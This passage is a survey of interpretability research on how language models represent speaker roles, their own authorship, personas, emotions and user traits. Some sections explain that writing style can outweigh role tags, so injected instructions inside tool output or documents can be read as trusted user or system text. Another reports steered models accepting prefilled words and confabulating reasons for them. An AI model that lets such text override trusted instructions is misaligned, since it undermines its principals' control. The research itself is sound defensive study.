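The probe had never been trained on a conversation, but it identified the roles well when the tags were correct. Its readings hardly changed when the tags were removed, or in the last version. If it responded only to tags, it should have failed to identify the roles without them and assigned everything in the last version to the user. Text that sounds like reasoning seems to move the model's activations in the same direction as the tags for reasoning do.

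Rewording had a much larger effect than retagging. On a larger set of passages in the style of the model's reasoning, all inside the user's tags, the probe's average score for "reasoning" was 79%. Turning the clipped fragments into ordinary sentences lowered it to 42%, and replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65%. The word "The" strongly raised the score for reasoning only when it had no space before it. In this model's chat format, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so its first word also has no space before it.

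Explicitly naming the source of a passage also affects the probe. Ye and colleagues put one fixed passage into 212 different frames, some of which named a source. Frames that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the probe scored the passage as the user's.

### The same test in four models

They then took 200 real conversations, had each of four models write its own replies, and wrapped everything in tool output tags.

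| Model | User's text read as the user's: correct tags → tool tags | Assistant's text read as the assistant's: correct tags → tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% → 87.6% | 96.8% → 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% → 85.2% | 100.0% → 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% → 78.7% | 99.8% → 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% → 75.7% | 92.7% → 90.4% |

The user's text keeps a reading of 76 to 88% in all four models, and the probe never assigns more than 20% to "tool". If the tags determined the reading, the second number in each pair would be close to zero.

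A small drop from a percentage near 100 can mean a large drop in the odds, though. In gpt-oss-20b, the fall from 99.7% to 87.6% cuts the odds from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. This conversion is only approximate because the percentages are averages, but it suggests that the tag has a considerable effect in that model and that style has a larger one. In the other three models, the odds fell by about half or less.

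### Early text reads as system text

System prompts vary in style but usually come at the start of a conversation. To test whether position matters more than the tag, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens from the start. The untagged text at the beginning got a system reading of almost 100%, and the reading fell nearly steadily with distance from there. The real system prompt got about 5%.

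The probe can't have learned this from its own training data, where every role occupied the same positions. The model itself must have learned to process early text in a way that resembles the effect of the system tag. This experiment covered only one model, which has probably never encountered a system prompt in the middle of a jumbled transcript. The reading also fell with distance when the system prompt was in its normal place.

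### Does one reading mean one variable?

Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style activate the same internal feature, which for reasoning amounts to "this is my reasoning". A footnote adds an important qualification, that what tags activate and what style activates are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

Suppose that activations consist of two numbers. The user tag adds (+1, 0), the tool tag adds (−1, 0), and web text adds nothing. A probe trained on web text inside these tags would learn to read only the first number. Now suppose that writing in a user's style adds (+3, +3). A user's question then gives (4, 3) inside the user tag and (2, 3) inside the tool tag. The first number is positive both times, so the probe classifies both as user text. But the first number minus the second is +1 under the user tag and −1 under the tool tag. A later layer that computed this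 difference could recover the tag perfectly, even though the probe's results seem to show that style has overridden it.

Training another probe on conversational text in every combination of style and tag could test this. If the probe could still identify the tag from a user's question placed inside tool tags, the model would be representing style and tag separately. Information about the tag could also remain in the keys and values at the tags, which the probe never reads.

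It is also unclear whether the probe detects who wrote the text, who sent it, or what kind of writing it is. If Marta pastes an assistant's earlier reply into her own message, a state that marks those sentences as an assistant's would match their writer but not their sender. The state might also represent only the style, just as a reader can recognise legal prose without knowing which lawyer wrote it. These possibilities are hard to separate because the writer, the sender and the kind of writing nearly always go together in the training chats, and the probe has a single set of labels for all three.

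The main limitation of these experiments is that they change the tags and the wording rather than editing the activations directly. They show that style affects the state the probe measures, but not that this state affects what the model does. The closest test leaves the text unchanged and uses 160 prompts in which the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions. The ratio of the probe's system reading to its user reading predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) This makes it more likely that the model uses the state, but something else about the prompts could influence both the reading and the choice. A proper test would swap the part of the activation that the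 probe measures, without changing the text or tags, and check whether the model treats the passage as someone else's.

If models use this state, developers can't rely on tags alone to stop a model from giving untrusted text the authority of a trusted source.

### Weaker separation in newer models

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) trained role probes the same way on newer Qwen and Gemma models. They put every test case into the same template, a task followed by a document, inside a single user message. Only some of the documents contained instructions addressed to the model. The tags and template never varied, so any difference in the probes' outputs had to come from the documents.

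Documents with instructions tended to get a higher system reading than documents without them, but the two groups overlapped a lot. The AUROC was 0.707 for Qwen and 0.770 for Gemma. It was higher for instructions the model went on to follow (0.822 for Qwen and 0.802 for Gemma) than for those it didn't (0.631 and 0.757).

These figures look much weaker than the clean separation in the tomato conversation, but they don't contradict it. Ye and colleagues mostly asked whether the probe could tell a user's text from an assistant's, whereas Gupta and Tembey asked whether one part of a user's message looked more like a system prompt than another. A document that gives orders may resemble a system prompt in some ways and still read mainly as a document. Gupta and Tembey also warn that the link with the model's behaviour may come from differences in wording, length or source. In the newer models,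 too, content alone can shift the reading. Their test had no conflicting tags, so it remains unknown whether style would still outweigh one in these models.

### Can a model recognise its own writing?

A model processes text the same way whether or not it wrote the text. At each token, the activations depend only on the weights and the tokens so far. If a developer fills the assistant's turn with exactly the words the model would have generated, every activation will be the same as if the model had generated them, apart from rounding errors. The model keeps no separate record of having chosen a word, so it can recognise its own words only by how well they match what it would have written.

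Some researchers go further and hold that a model has no special relation to any of the voices in a text. They see a language model as a simulator that can play any character found in its training texts. The Assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays by default, would be just one of these characters, the one that the chat format happens to call up. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) traces this view to the pseudonymous writer Janus and to Murray Shanahan.

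Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for a state that marks text as the model's own. They showed the model one text at a time, either a summary or a continuation of a passage, and asked whether it had written the text. They measured how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a person's. The model scored 57.2%, 61.0%, 52.3% and 65.8% on four collections of texts, where guessing gives 50%. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

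Instruction tuning gives the model a limited ability to recognise its own writing. When it had to pick its own text from a pair, with all texts trimmed to the same length, it still did better than chance against human writing but had little or no success against text from other chat models. It may be detecting the general style of chat models rather than its own.

They then subtracted the average activation on people's texts from the average on the model's own texts, using only pairs that the model had judged correctly. They also removed whatever this vector shared with simple contrasts such as "yes" and "no" or "I" and "she". Steering with the vector near the middle of the network made the model claim every test text as its own, or deny having written any. Erasing the vector lowered the model's claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%, and did not affect its answers to unrelated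 yes-or-no questions.

The vector could produce both of these effects by making the answer "I wrote it" more likely, without affecting whether the model recognizes its own text. To test this, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only to the words of the text being judged, and not to the token where the model answers. The model's answers still changed, even when it had to choose between two texts by number, where neither number by itself means "I wrote it".

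The vector can evidently mark a text's authorship, but it is less clear that the model normally relies on it to do so. Erasing the vector from the words of a text made the model less confident in the right answer in only 53 to 58% of trials, barely more than the 50% expected if erasing it made no difference. The texts that activate the vector most are cheerful and conversational, and those that activate it least are unpleasant or technical. We would expect this if the vector represented the style that chat models learn in training, and the model used that style as a clue to authorship.

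### Recognition without being asked

G. and Lindsey measured whether models respond to their own writing when nobody asks about it. They used the entropy of a model's prediction at each token,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over every possible next token *v*. It is low when the model is nearly certain of what comes next. Five instruction-tuned models from different families answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read everyone's answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats, in those with about 70 billion. A base model showed no such gap.

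The role tag matters a good deal here. The researchers followed the effect through the stages of training in OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion weights. After fine-tuning on example responses, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only inside the assistant's tags. Elsewhere, it had higher entropy on its own text. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the lower entropy to text inside the user's tags and to text with no tags.

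A model can have low entropy without representing authorship. Its own text contains few words to which it assigned low probability, and G. and Lindsey found an internal state that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Steering this state towards surprise raised entropy, and steering it the other way lowered it. A model's entropy may therefore fall simply because a text keeps matching its predictions. But predictability can't be the only basis on which models identify text as their own. The large Llama model that G. and Lindsey mostly used has low entropy on texts it has memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never identifies them as its own.

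### Words placed in the model's mouth

Developers can *prefill* a reply by writing its opening words under the assistant's tag and letting the model continue. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used prefilling on several of Anthropic's Claude models. The experimenters asked each model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but they prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked whether it had meant to say that word, and the models usually answered that it was an accident.

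In some trials, the experimenters added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the filled-in word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word, at the question about whether the model had meant it, had no similar effect. The text was the same in every case, so the model must have judged partly from states it had computed before the word appeared.

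The experimenters describe these states as the model's prior intentions. A more modest reading is that the vector stops the word from seeming out of place, as if bread had already been mentioned. The models could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector had not simply replaced what they read. But a state that makes a word seem relevant is hard to distinguish from a plan to say it.

G. and Lindsey ran a similar test on Llama. They asked it to think of a food and describe it, then to report whether anyone had prefilled its answer. After it had answered freely, they overwrote the keys and values stored at the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported a prefill that had never happened. The replacement caused this error in all eight subjects they tried, at least with the right timing. When they instead prefilled an answer about haggis, the model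 detected the prefill, but the same replacement made it stop doing so. Across five subjects, the probability it gave to "prefilled" started between 0.56 and 0.99 and fell below 0.01 in all but one case, where it fell to 0.16.

Here too there is a simpler explanation than a stored plan, because the replacement also changes what the user appears to have asked for. If the user asks about haggis and the answer is about pizza, it is reasonable to guess that the answer was prefilled.

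The replacement worked even when it came after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with the earlier context only when asked, rather than marking each word as its own or foreign as it reads. When G. and Lindsey replaced only the directions that track surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. Replacing only the remaining directions reproduced the whole effect. So a model's growing certainty on its own text comes from a different mechanism than its answer to a question about that text. Similarly, models can give one year when asked but use verbs that imply another.

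### Is the Assistant just one character among many?

If the Assistant were only one of many characters, a model should judge authorship the same way whether it is playing a pirate or the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, under instructions such as "You are a pirate". Then, as each character and as the ordinary Assistant, it judged whether it had written the summaries.

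As the Assistant, the model gave an average probability of 89% to answering "me" for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's. This probability fell steadily with a character's distance from the Assistant in activation space, with a correlation of −0.88. For most other characters, distance was a much poorer guide. The judgements also weren't symmetrical. As the pirate, the model gave an average probability of 97% to "me" for the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only 30% for the pirate's.

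For characters unlike the Assistant, the best predictor compared two entropies on the same summary:

advantage = H(as the Assistant) − H(as the character judging).

The pirate tends to claim a summary if the model predicts it better as the pirate than as the Assistant, regardless of who wrote it. G. tested each of the other 22 characters as the reference in place of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but among the worst for characters close to it. The poor results for close characters are only limited evidence against the formula. The librarian, for example, predicts text almost exactly as the Assistant does, so the difference between their predictions is near zero on every summary and gives little basis for predicting which ones the librarian will claim.

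G. suggests that the model weighs whether the current character or the Assistant wrote the text. This is a conjecture based on correlations, and G. didn't find the mechanism. A less interesting explanation is that the Assistant is a good standard of comparison because it is the model's default, while the other characters in this experiment exist only as instructions added to the model. Testing a model fine-tuned to be a pirate by default would help to decide between these explanations. If the model uses whatever character training has made the default as its reference, the pirate should replace the Assistant in that role.

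Even on that reading, the simulator view needs amending for instruction-tuned models. G. and Lindsey also varied the character, and found that entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest when that character was the Assistant. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, so further training gives one character a special place among those the model can play.

A model's judgment of whether it wrote a text can also depend on the tokens around that text. G. steered the large Llama model along a direction related to entropy, at different places in the prompt. Steering at the tokens before a human-written summary raised the model's probability of claiming to have written it from 0.16 to as much as 0.71. Steering only at the words of the summary never made the model claim a person's text, and steering there in either direction made it deny writing its own. In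 the small Llama model, however, Ackerman and Panickssery found that applying a vector at the words was enough to change the model's answer. Both results could be right, since the experiments used different vectors. The model may store style at the words and the standard for judging them in the surrounding context.

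## Are a speaker's traits and moods stored with that speaker?

A model has to keep track of what Marta and Mr Novak are each like, as well as which of them said what. Marta is worried about money and Mr Novak has been evasive, and a good reply should take both into account without sounding worried or evasive itself.

A model could represent a speaker's traits and moods in two ways. It could keep a lasting record for each character, such as an internal state that means "Marta is worried" throughout the conversation, even while the assistant is replying. Or it could have a single state that means "the person speaking now is worried" and update it at every turn. Like the word "I", that state would describe whoever is speaking at that point in the conversation.

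### Two speakers with unrelated moods

Ordinary conversations rarely distinguish between these designs, because an excited message usually gets an excited reply. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's own model. They separated the two speakers' moods by having a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant whose emotions were chosen independently at random, such as excited for the human and melancholy for the assistant. For each of 171 emotions, they then computed four directions in activation space.

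| | At the human's words | At the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The direction for the human's anger during the human's words was very similar to the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's words. The two directions for the other speaker's anger were also very similar to each other. But present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly perpendicular, so a probe for the present speaker's anger would pick up almost nothing of the other speaker's. This is the pattern expected if the model has a code for whoever is speaking. If it kept a lasting record for each character, the direction for a character's emotion should be similar whether or not that character is speaking.

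Sofroniew and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, and again when they presented those dialogues as a story the assistant was telling, so it isn't specific to chats with an assistant.

The code is therefore relational, in that a direction in it represents that whoever is speaking is angry, without specifying who that is. To identify Marta as the angry one, the model has to combine that direction with information about whose turn it is, perhaps from the states that role tags and writing style produce.

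A record for each character could have gone unnoticed if its place varied from one dialogue to the next. The human always spoke first in these dialogues, so a record tied to the human's role, or to the first speaker, would have been in the same place every time and would have made the rows match. Sofroniew and colleagues also allow that the model may have representations specific to the Assistant that they didn't find. The dialogues had only two speakers, so they don't show what happens with three. While the assistant answers Marta, she and Mr Novak are both "other" speakers, and a single direction for worry wouldn't distinguish her worry from his.

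### Another speaker's anger, or the response to it?

Emotions are arranged in much the same way in both sets of directions, so two emotions that are close together in one set are usually close in the other. The model seems to represent the same range of emotions twice, once for each side of the conversation.

Steering suggests that the second set contains something more. Sofroniew and colleagues greeted the model with "Hi, Claude." and added one vector at a time as it replied. With the present-speaker vector for fear, the model wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker vector for fear, it wrote "You're safe," and with the one for anger, it apologized. Not every reply made sense, since the one for surprise welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

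The other-speaker vector for anger might therefore represent the other person's anger, an apologetic response to it, or both. Its closest present-speaker vectors were "sorry" (a cosine of 0.355), "guilty" (0.338) and "docile" (0.332). But "sorry" accounts for only about 13% of the vector's squared length, so the vector can't simply be an instruction to be sorry. Across all emotions, intense ones in the other speaker tended to go with calmer ones in the present speaker (a correlation of −0.47), while the pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was almost uncorrelated (0.07).

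Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the dialogues themselves could have produced these similarities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues, and it may have followed its instructions better when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair, such as an angry human and an apologetic assistant.

### The search for a lasting mood

The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the words that come next, rather than a speaker's lasting mood. A lasting mood would be the sadness that someone who lost their job this morning still feels while ordering a coffee. The emotion that the vectors follow need not be the speaker's own. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol. A "terrified" vector computed from short stories was more active in the later layers at the user's words when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when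 it was 1,000 mg.

They therefore looked for a probe that would detect a speaker's mood at every token, even when the mood has no bearing on what the speaker is saying. Each test dialogue began with a preamble that described one character's emotion. They then used a logistic regression to identify which of 15 emotions it was from the activations at that character's turns. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067.

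| What the character does after the preamble | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind a different one | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 0.760 |
| Discusses other people | 0.826 |

The neutral topics are the cleanest test because the researchers added a preamble to conversations with no emotional content, so the character's own words held no trace of the mood. For hidden emotions, the model that wrote the character's lines was given the character's emotion, and it may have left traces that people would miss but a probe can detect. Even an accuracy of 0.386 is almost six times chance. However, the preamble had stated the emotion shortly before, and the model could still attend to it.

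Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents. It responded weakly, and the passages with the strongest responses had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training dialogues. The weak responses are the better evidence that it did not detect unexpressed moods. The lack of emotional content is not conclusive by itself, because a probe for unexpressed moods should respond to some passages that show no emotion.

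Sofroniew and colleagues also used the dialogues with hidden emotions to compute vectors for the hidden emotion alone. The anger vector responded to people who said they weren't angry in situations where they might well have been. In another test, a character who owed $30,000 to a man who had threatened to kill him admitted that he was afraid, but when the model was steered with the fear vector, he insisted that he wasn't afraid of anything. The vector seems to represent the concealment of fear, which shows in what a character says next, rather than a persistent, unspoken fear.

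### Fetching a mood when it is needed

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest two reasons their probe might miss a lasting mood, if one exists. The model could encode the mood nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe can't read it. Or the mood could remain in the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it.

The second suggestion fits how these models work. Only attention moves information between tokens, so even if a probe could read a speaker's mood at every token, attention would have to bring it to each one. Attention might do this at every token or only where the mood affects the next word. In the second case, the representation at the word "deposit" doesn't have to encode Marta's worry, because the keys and values at "I still have no money" keep it available.

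In 16 short texts about two people with different emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues saw the vector for a person's emotion become active again when a later word referred to that person. For example, when "her" referred to the calm friend, the "calm" vector was inactive in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. How a model links each emotion to the right person is a question about binding.

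A blog post, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), tested a model's recall of user beliefs by blocking that recall. The experiment used Qwen3-8B and 121 claims about the world, many of them common myths, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. In each conversation, a simulated user implied that they believed the claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. The conversation then moved to another topic for three to six turns before the user returned to the claim with a neutral question. At the last token of that question, a linear probe identified the user's belief with 81.7% accuracy on claims it hadn't been trained on. A classifier based only on which words occurred in the text reached 57.9%.

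The author then prevented the last token from attending to the user's first message, in every layer and head, and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell to 38–40%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. A second probe, which predicted whether the claim was actually true, stayed above 80% accuracy, so blocking attention hadn't damaged the activations in general.

This result is stronger than it may look, because the last token could still attend to everything after the first message. If the model had passed the user's belief along from token to token, the last token should have been able to get it from the turns in between. Instead, the model apparently retrieved the belief from the original message. The author notes that a persistent state could still exist in a form the probe can't read.

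The experiments did not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Neither steering along the belief direction nor activation patching reliably affected the replies, although the patching code may have contained a bug. The author attributes the failure to the low cosines between the belief directions for different claims, only 0.1 to 0.2, and concludes that there is no easily accessible subspace for user beliefs. But the probe worked on new claims, so the directions must have something in common. If each consists of a shared part plus an unrelated part, a cosine of 0.15 means that the shared part makes up about 15% of the squared length, which could be enough for a probe but too little for steering.

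### Age, gender, education and status

Developers have a practical interest in how models infer a user's traits, which change more slowly than moods or beliefs. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an early tool that let users see and change these inferences. It ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model now several generations old.

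They trained two linear probes for each trait. For the *reading probe*, they appended the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) to the conversation and used the activation at its last token. The *control probe* used the activation at the last token of the user's own message. They then used each probe's weights to steer the model's replies to 30 questions per trait, once towards each of two contrasting values, such as adolescent and older adult. Steering counted as successful if GPT-4 could match the two replies to their values, which it would do half the time by guessing.

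| Trait | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The reading probe was slightly more accurate, but the control probe was better for steering. This would make sense if the unfinished sentence makes the model gather what it needs to name the trait, while the model's state at the end of the user's message already contains the information that will shape the reply. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the control probe steered better because it learned from states in which the model was preparing for many different tasks.

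The high accuracies are due in good part to the data. Language models wrote the conversations, following instructions such as to make the user's gender evident. GPT-4 identified the intended age, gender or status from the text alone in 88 to 95% of cases. With 19 real users, the probes' average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78% after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

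The steering results are harder to dismiss, because steering also changed details that nobody had trained the probes on. The model's first answer to a question about transport to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered the model towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. A participant planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives made the same change and got an eight-day itinerary.

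Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the probe was wrong about the user but right about how the model would behave. In one, the probe classified a man as a woman, and the model went on suggesting dresses to him. We would expect this if the model had misrepresented the user.

These experiments don't show that the traits are attached to the user, because in nearly every conversation the user is the only person whose age or income matters. If Marta asked what to buy for her grandmother's eightieth birthday, a state for "older adult" might become active because the conversation was about an old person. To test for attachment to the user, researchers would have to vary the traits of the user and of a third person independently, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the emotions of two speakers.

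### A persona in a single word

Developers also often assign traits to the assistant through the system prompt. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) traces where a model stores such a trait. The researchers gave three small models (1 to 3 billion weights) about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, and told them to answer as a "good student", a "bad student", an "Asian student" and so on. The prompts for any two personas differed by only one word.

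The personas had little effect on the answers. A negative description lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.0027 compared with a positive one. Poonia and Jain therefore limited patching to questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and wrongly as another. They copied the output of one layer at a time from the correct run into the wrong one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose relative to the average for all four options.

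In the smallest model, the early MLP layers (1 to 3) and the middle attention layers (9 to 11) mattered most. Replacing the first MLP layer's output at the persona word alone worked almost as well as replacing it at every token. From the second layer on, the effect of replacing the MLP output at that word quickly fell to little or nothing.

The result for the first layer is almost guaranteed, since patching a word that early is close to changing it in the prompt. The results for the attention layers are more informative because they suggest that the model retrieves the persona from that word later. Several attention heads that affected the answers also attended more to words for race than to words for other personas. When Poonia and Jain replaced the early activations for a race word with those for a word like "good", these heads attended to the word much less.

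These models seem to store a persona mainly where the prompt states it and retrieve it from there through attention. They don't seem to keep it active at every token, even though it applies to the whole conversation. This is a lasting record of a kind, but it is attached to a place in the text and not to a character. The evidence is limited to tiny effects in small models, and to a prompt with only one persona.

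### Separating slow context from new information

If a model did keep a mood or persona active from token to token, researchers could still miss it because of the tools they use. One popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this builds in a false assumption about language. A sparse autoencoder minimises

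Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − D zₜ‖² + λ R(zₜ) ),

where *xₜ* is the activation at token *t*, *D* is the dictionary, *zₜ* lists how strongly each direction is active, and *R* penalises the use of many directions. Each term in the sum concerns a single token. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other. But if Mr Novak is speaking at one token, he is almost certainly still speaking at the next.

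The assumption has practical consequences. If a sparse autoencoder can use only 20 directions per token, the speaker, the speaker's mood, the topic and the language each take up one of the 20 at every token, even when none of them has changed. Lubana and colleagues found that activations grow more complex as a text goes on, but the limit stays the same. They prove that an autoencoder whose limit is too low for the activations must describe some nearly identical activations with different sets of directions. A steady state in the model could then look like a series of unrelated features.

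Their alternative divides each activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + novel part.

An attention operation learns to compute the predictable part from the activations at earlier tokens. Only the remaining, novel part has to be sparse. Lubana and colleagues trained this method and three standard sparse autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, and compared the results with the slowly and quickly changing parts of the model's activations. The scores below measure similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

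| | Slowly changing part | Quickly changing part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard autoencoders mostly capture what is new at each token. The predictable part made up 74 to 81% of the reconstructed activation by length, but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, because it changes little between tokens. A method based on differences between tokens can therefore miss most of what an activation contains.

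Lubana and colleagues also tested the method on 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. The novel part and the standard autoencoders showed little similarity in either case. In dialogues, they report, the predictable part moves along smooth paths that reflect the exchange between user and assistant.

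None of this identifies a state for the speaker, because topic, style and setting also change slowly and the method puts them all into the same predictable part. It also doesn't overturn the failed search for a lasting mood, since Sofroniew and colleagues used a supervised probe instead of a sparse autoencoder. But researchers could repeat that search on the predictable part alone, where new words would interfere less with a steady mood. If the probe then worked on natural documents as well, the model would have been encoding the mood all along. Researchers would still have to block attention to the original words to learn whether the model passes the mood from token to token or retrieves it from those words each time.

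## Can a model bind a claim to its speaker and its time?

Suppose a text contains the sentence "Anna said in May that the shop was open; Ben said in June that it was shut." A model that kept only a list of what the text mentions would have Anna, Ben, May, June, open and shut. The list would be the same if Anna and Ben had swapped claims, months or both, so it isn't enough to work out what Ben said. Researchers call this the *binding problem*, where *binding* means linking the right items together.

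A separate state for every combination of speaker, month and claim would require far too many states and wouldn't cover new combinations. It would be better for the model to combine states as it reads, using one for the speaker (such as Ben), one for the month (such as June) and one for the claim.

### Binding by multiplication

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this with *tensor products*. His method treats a structure as a set of *roles* and the *fillers* that occupy them. Leaving out the months for now, we can treat the speakers as roles and their claims as fillers. Each speaker and each claim has a vector. The tensor product (⊗) multiplies every number in a claim's vector by every number in its speaker's vector, which gives a grid of numbers.

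Take these invented vectors:

- open = (3, 1) and shut = (−1, 2)
- Anna = (1, 0) and Ben = (0, 1)

The memory of the whole sentence is the sum of two grids.

| | open ⊗ Anna | shut ⊗ Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, 0 | 0, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |

To recover Ben's claim, we multiply the entries in each row of the sum by the matching entries in Ben's vector and add the products. The top row gives 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and the bottom row gives 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Together they form (−1, 2), the vector for "shut". The same steps with Anna's vector give (3, 1), the vector for "open". If Anna and Ben had made each other's claims, the rows of the sum would be (−1, 3) and (2, 1), so the sum depends on who made which claim.

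This works perfectly because Anna's and Ben's vectors are perpendicular. If Ben's vector were (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with Anna's. The rows of the sum would become (2.4, −0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), and multiplying by Ben's vector would give (0.8, 2.6). This is the vector for "shut" plus 0.6 times the vector for "open", so the result for Ben would include part of Anna's claim.

We can avoid the leak by reading the grid with a different vector from the one that stored the claim. The vector (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to Anna's and has a dot product of 1 with Ben's, so it recovers his claim, (−1, 2), exactly. As Zhang and McCoy note, such a vector always exists if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. But this method becomes less useful as the speakers' vectors become more alike. If Ben's vector were (0.995, 0.1), reading his claim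 would require the vector (0, 10), which would also multiply any error in the second column by ten. And at most two vectors of two numbers can be linearly independent, so a third speaker would always cause leaks.

The most direct way to add the months is to multiply three vectors together and store open ⊗ Anna ⊗ May + shut ⊗ Ben ⊗ June, which takes a million numbers if each vector has 100. Binding each claim to its speaker and, separately, to its month would take fewer numbers. But if Anna and Ben had both said that the shop was open, the sum would bind "open" to Anna, Ben, May and June without showing who spoke in which month. A third option is to give each statement a label and bind the speaker, the month and the claim to that label. Finding out what Ben said then takes two steps, from Ben to the label and from the label to the claim.

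### Do activations have this form?

Zhang and McCoy's formula for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" is a tensor product followed by a linear transformation. They also used it to imitate activation patching. In one prompt, a linguist sees a student, and the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". In the matching prompt, an actor sees the student. They used the formula to calculate how the activation should change when one profession replaces the other as the subject, and made that change instead of copying an activation between runs. In three language models, the effects across layers and tokens correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching.

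The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model stores "linguist" and "subject" as separate parts. The sentences used 77 professions and five verbs, and the formula gave each word a vector of 128 numbers. Vectors of that length can be linearly independent for all 82 words. If they are, the linear transformation can assign an unrelated vector to every pairing of a word with a position. A model with unrelated states for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" could therefore produce the same result.

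In an exploratory experiment in the same paper that is more relevant to recombination, Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula without some pairings of words and positions. It still predicted activations for those pairings, as expected if the model reuses its parts. However, the researchers chose the roles themselves, and every sentence had the same pattern. In real text, the same claim can appear as "Ben said that it was shut", "according to Ben, it was shut" or a quotation with his name at the end.

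### Labels that link a person to a fact

Earlier evidence pointed to something closer to the third option, with labels. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, for example, and asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds the same *binding identifier* to a person and to the matching country:

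activation at "Bob" = vector for Bob + person label 2

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country label 2.

The two labels are different vectors that the model treats as a matching pair. Addition is enough because each word has its own token. If the model added everything into a single vector, that vector would not show which label belonged to which word.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between label 1 and label 2 by averaging over many texts. They then used this difference to swap the labels in LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight model, without changing the words. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fits the text.

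| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

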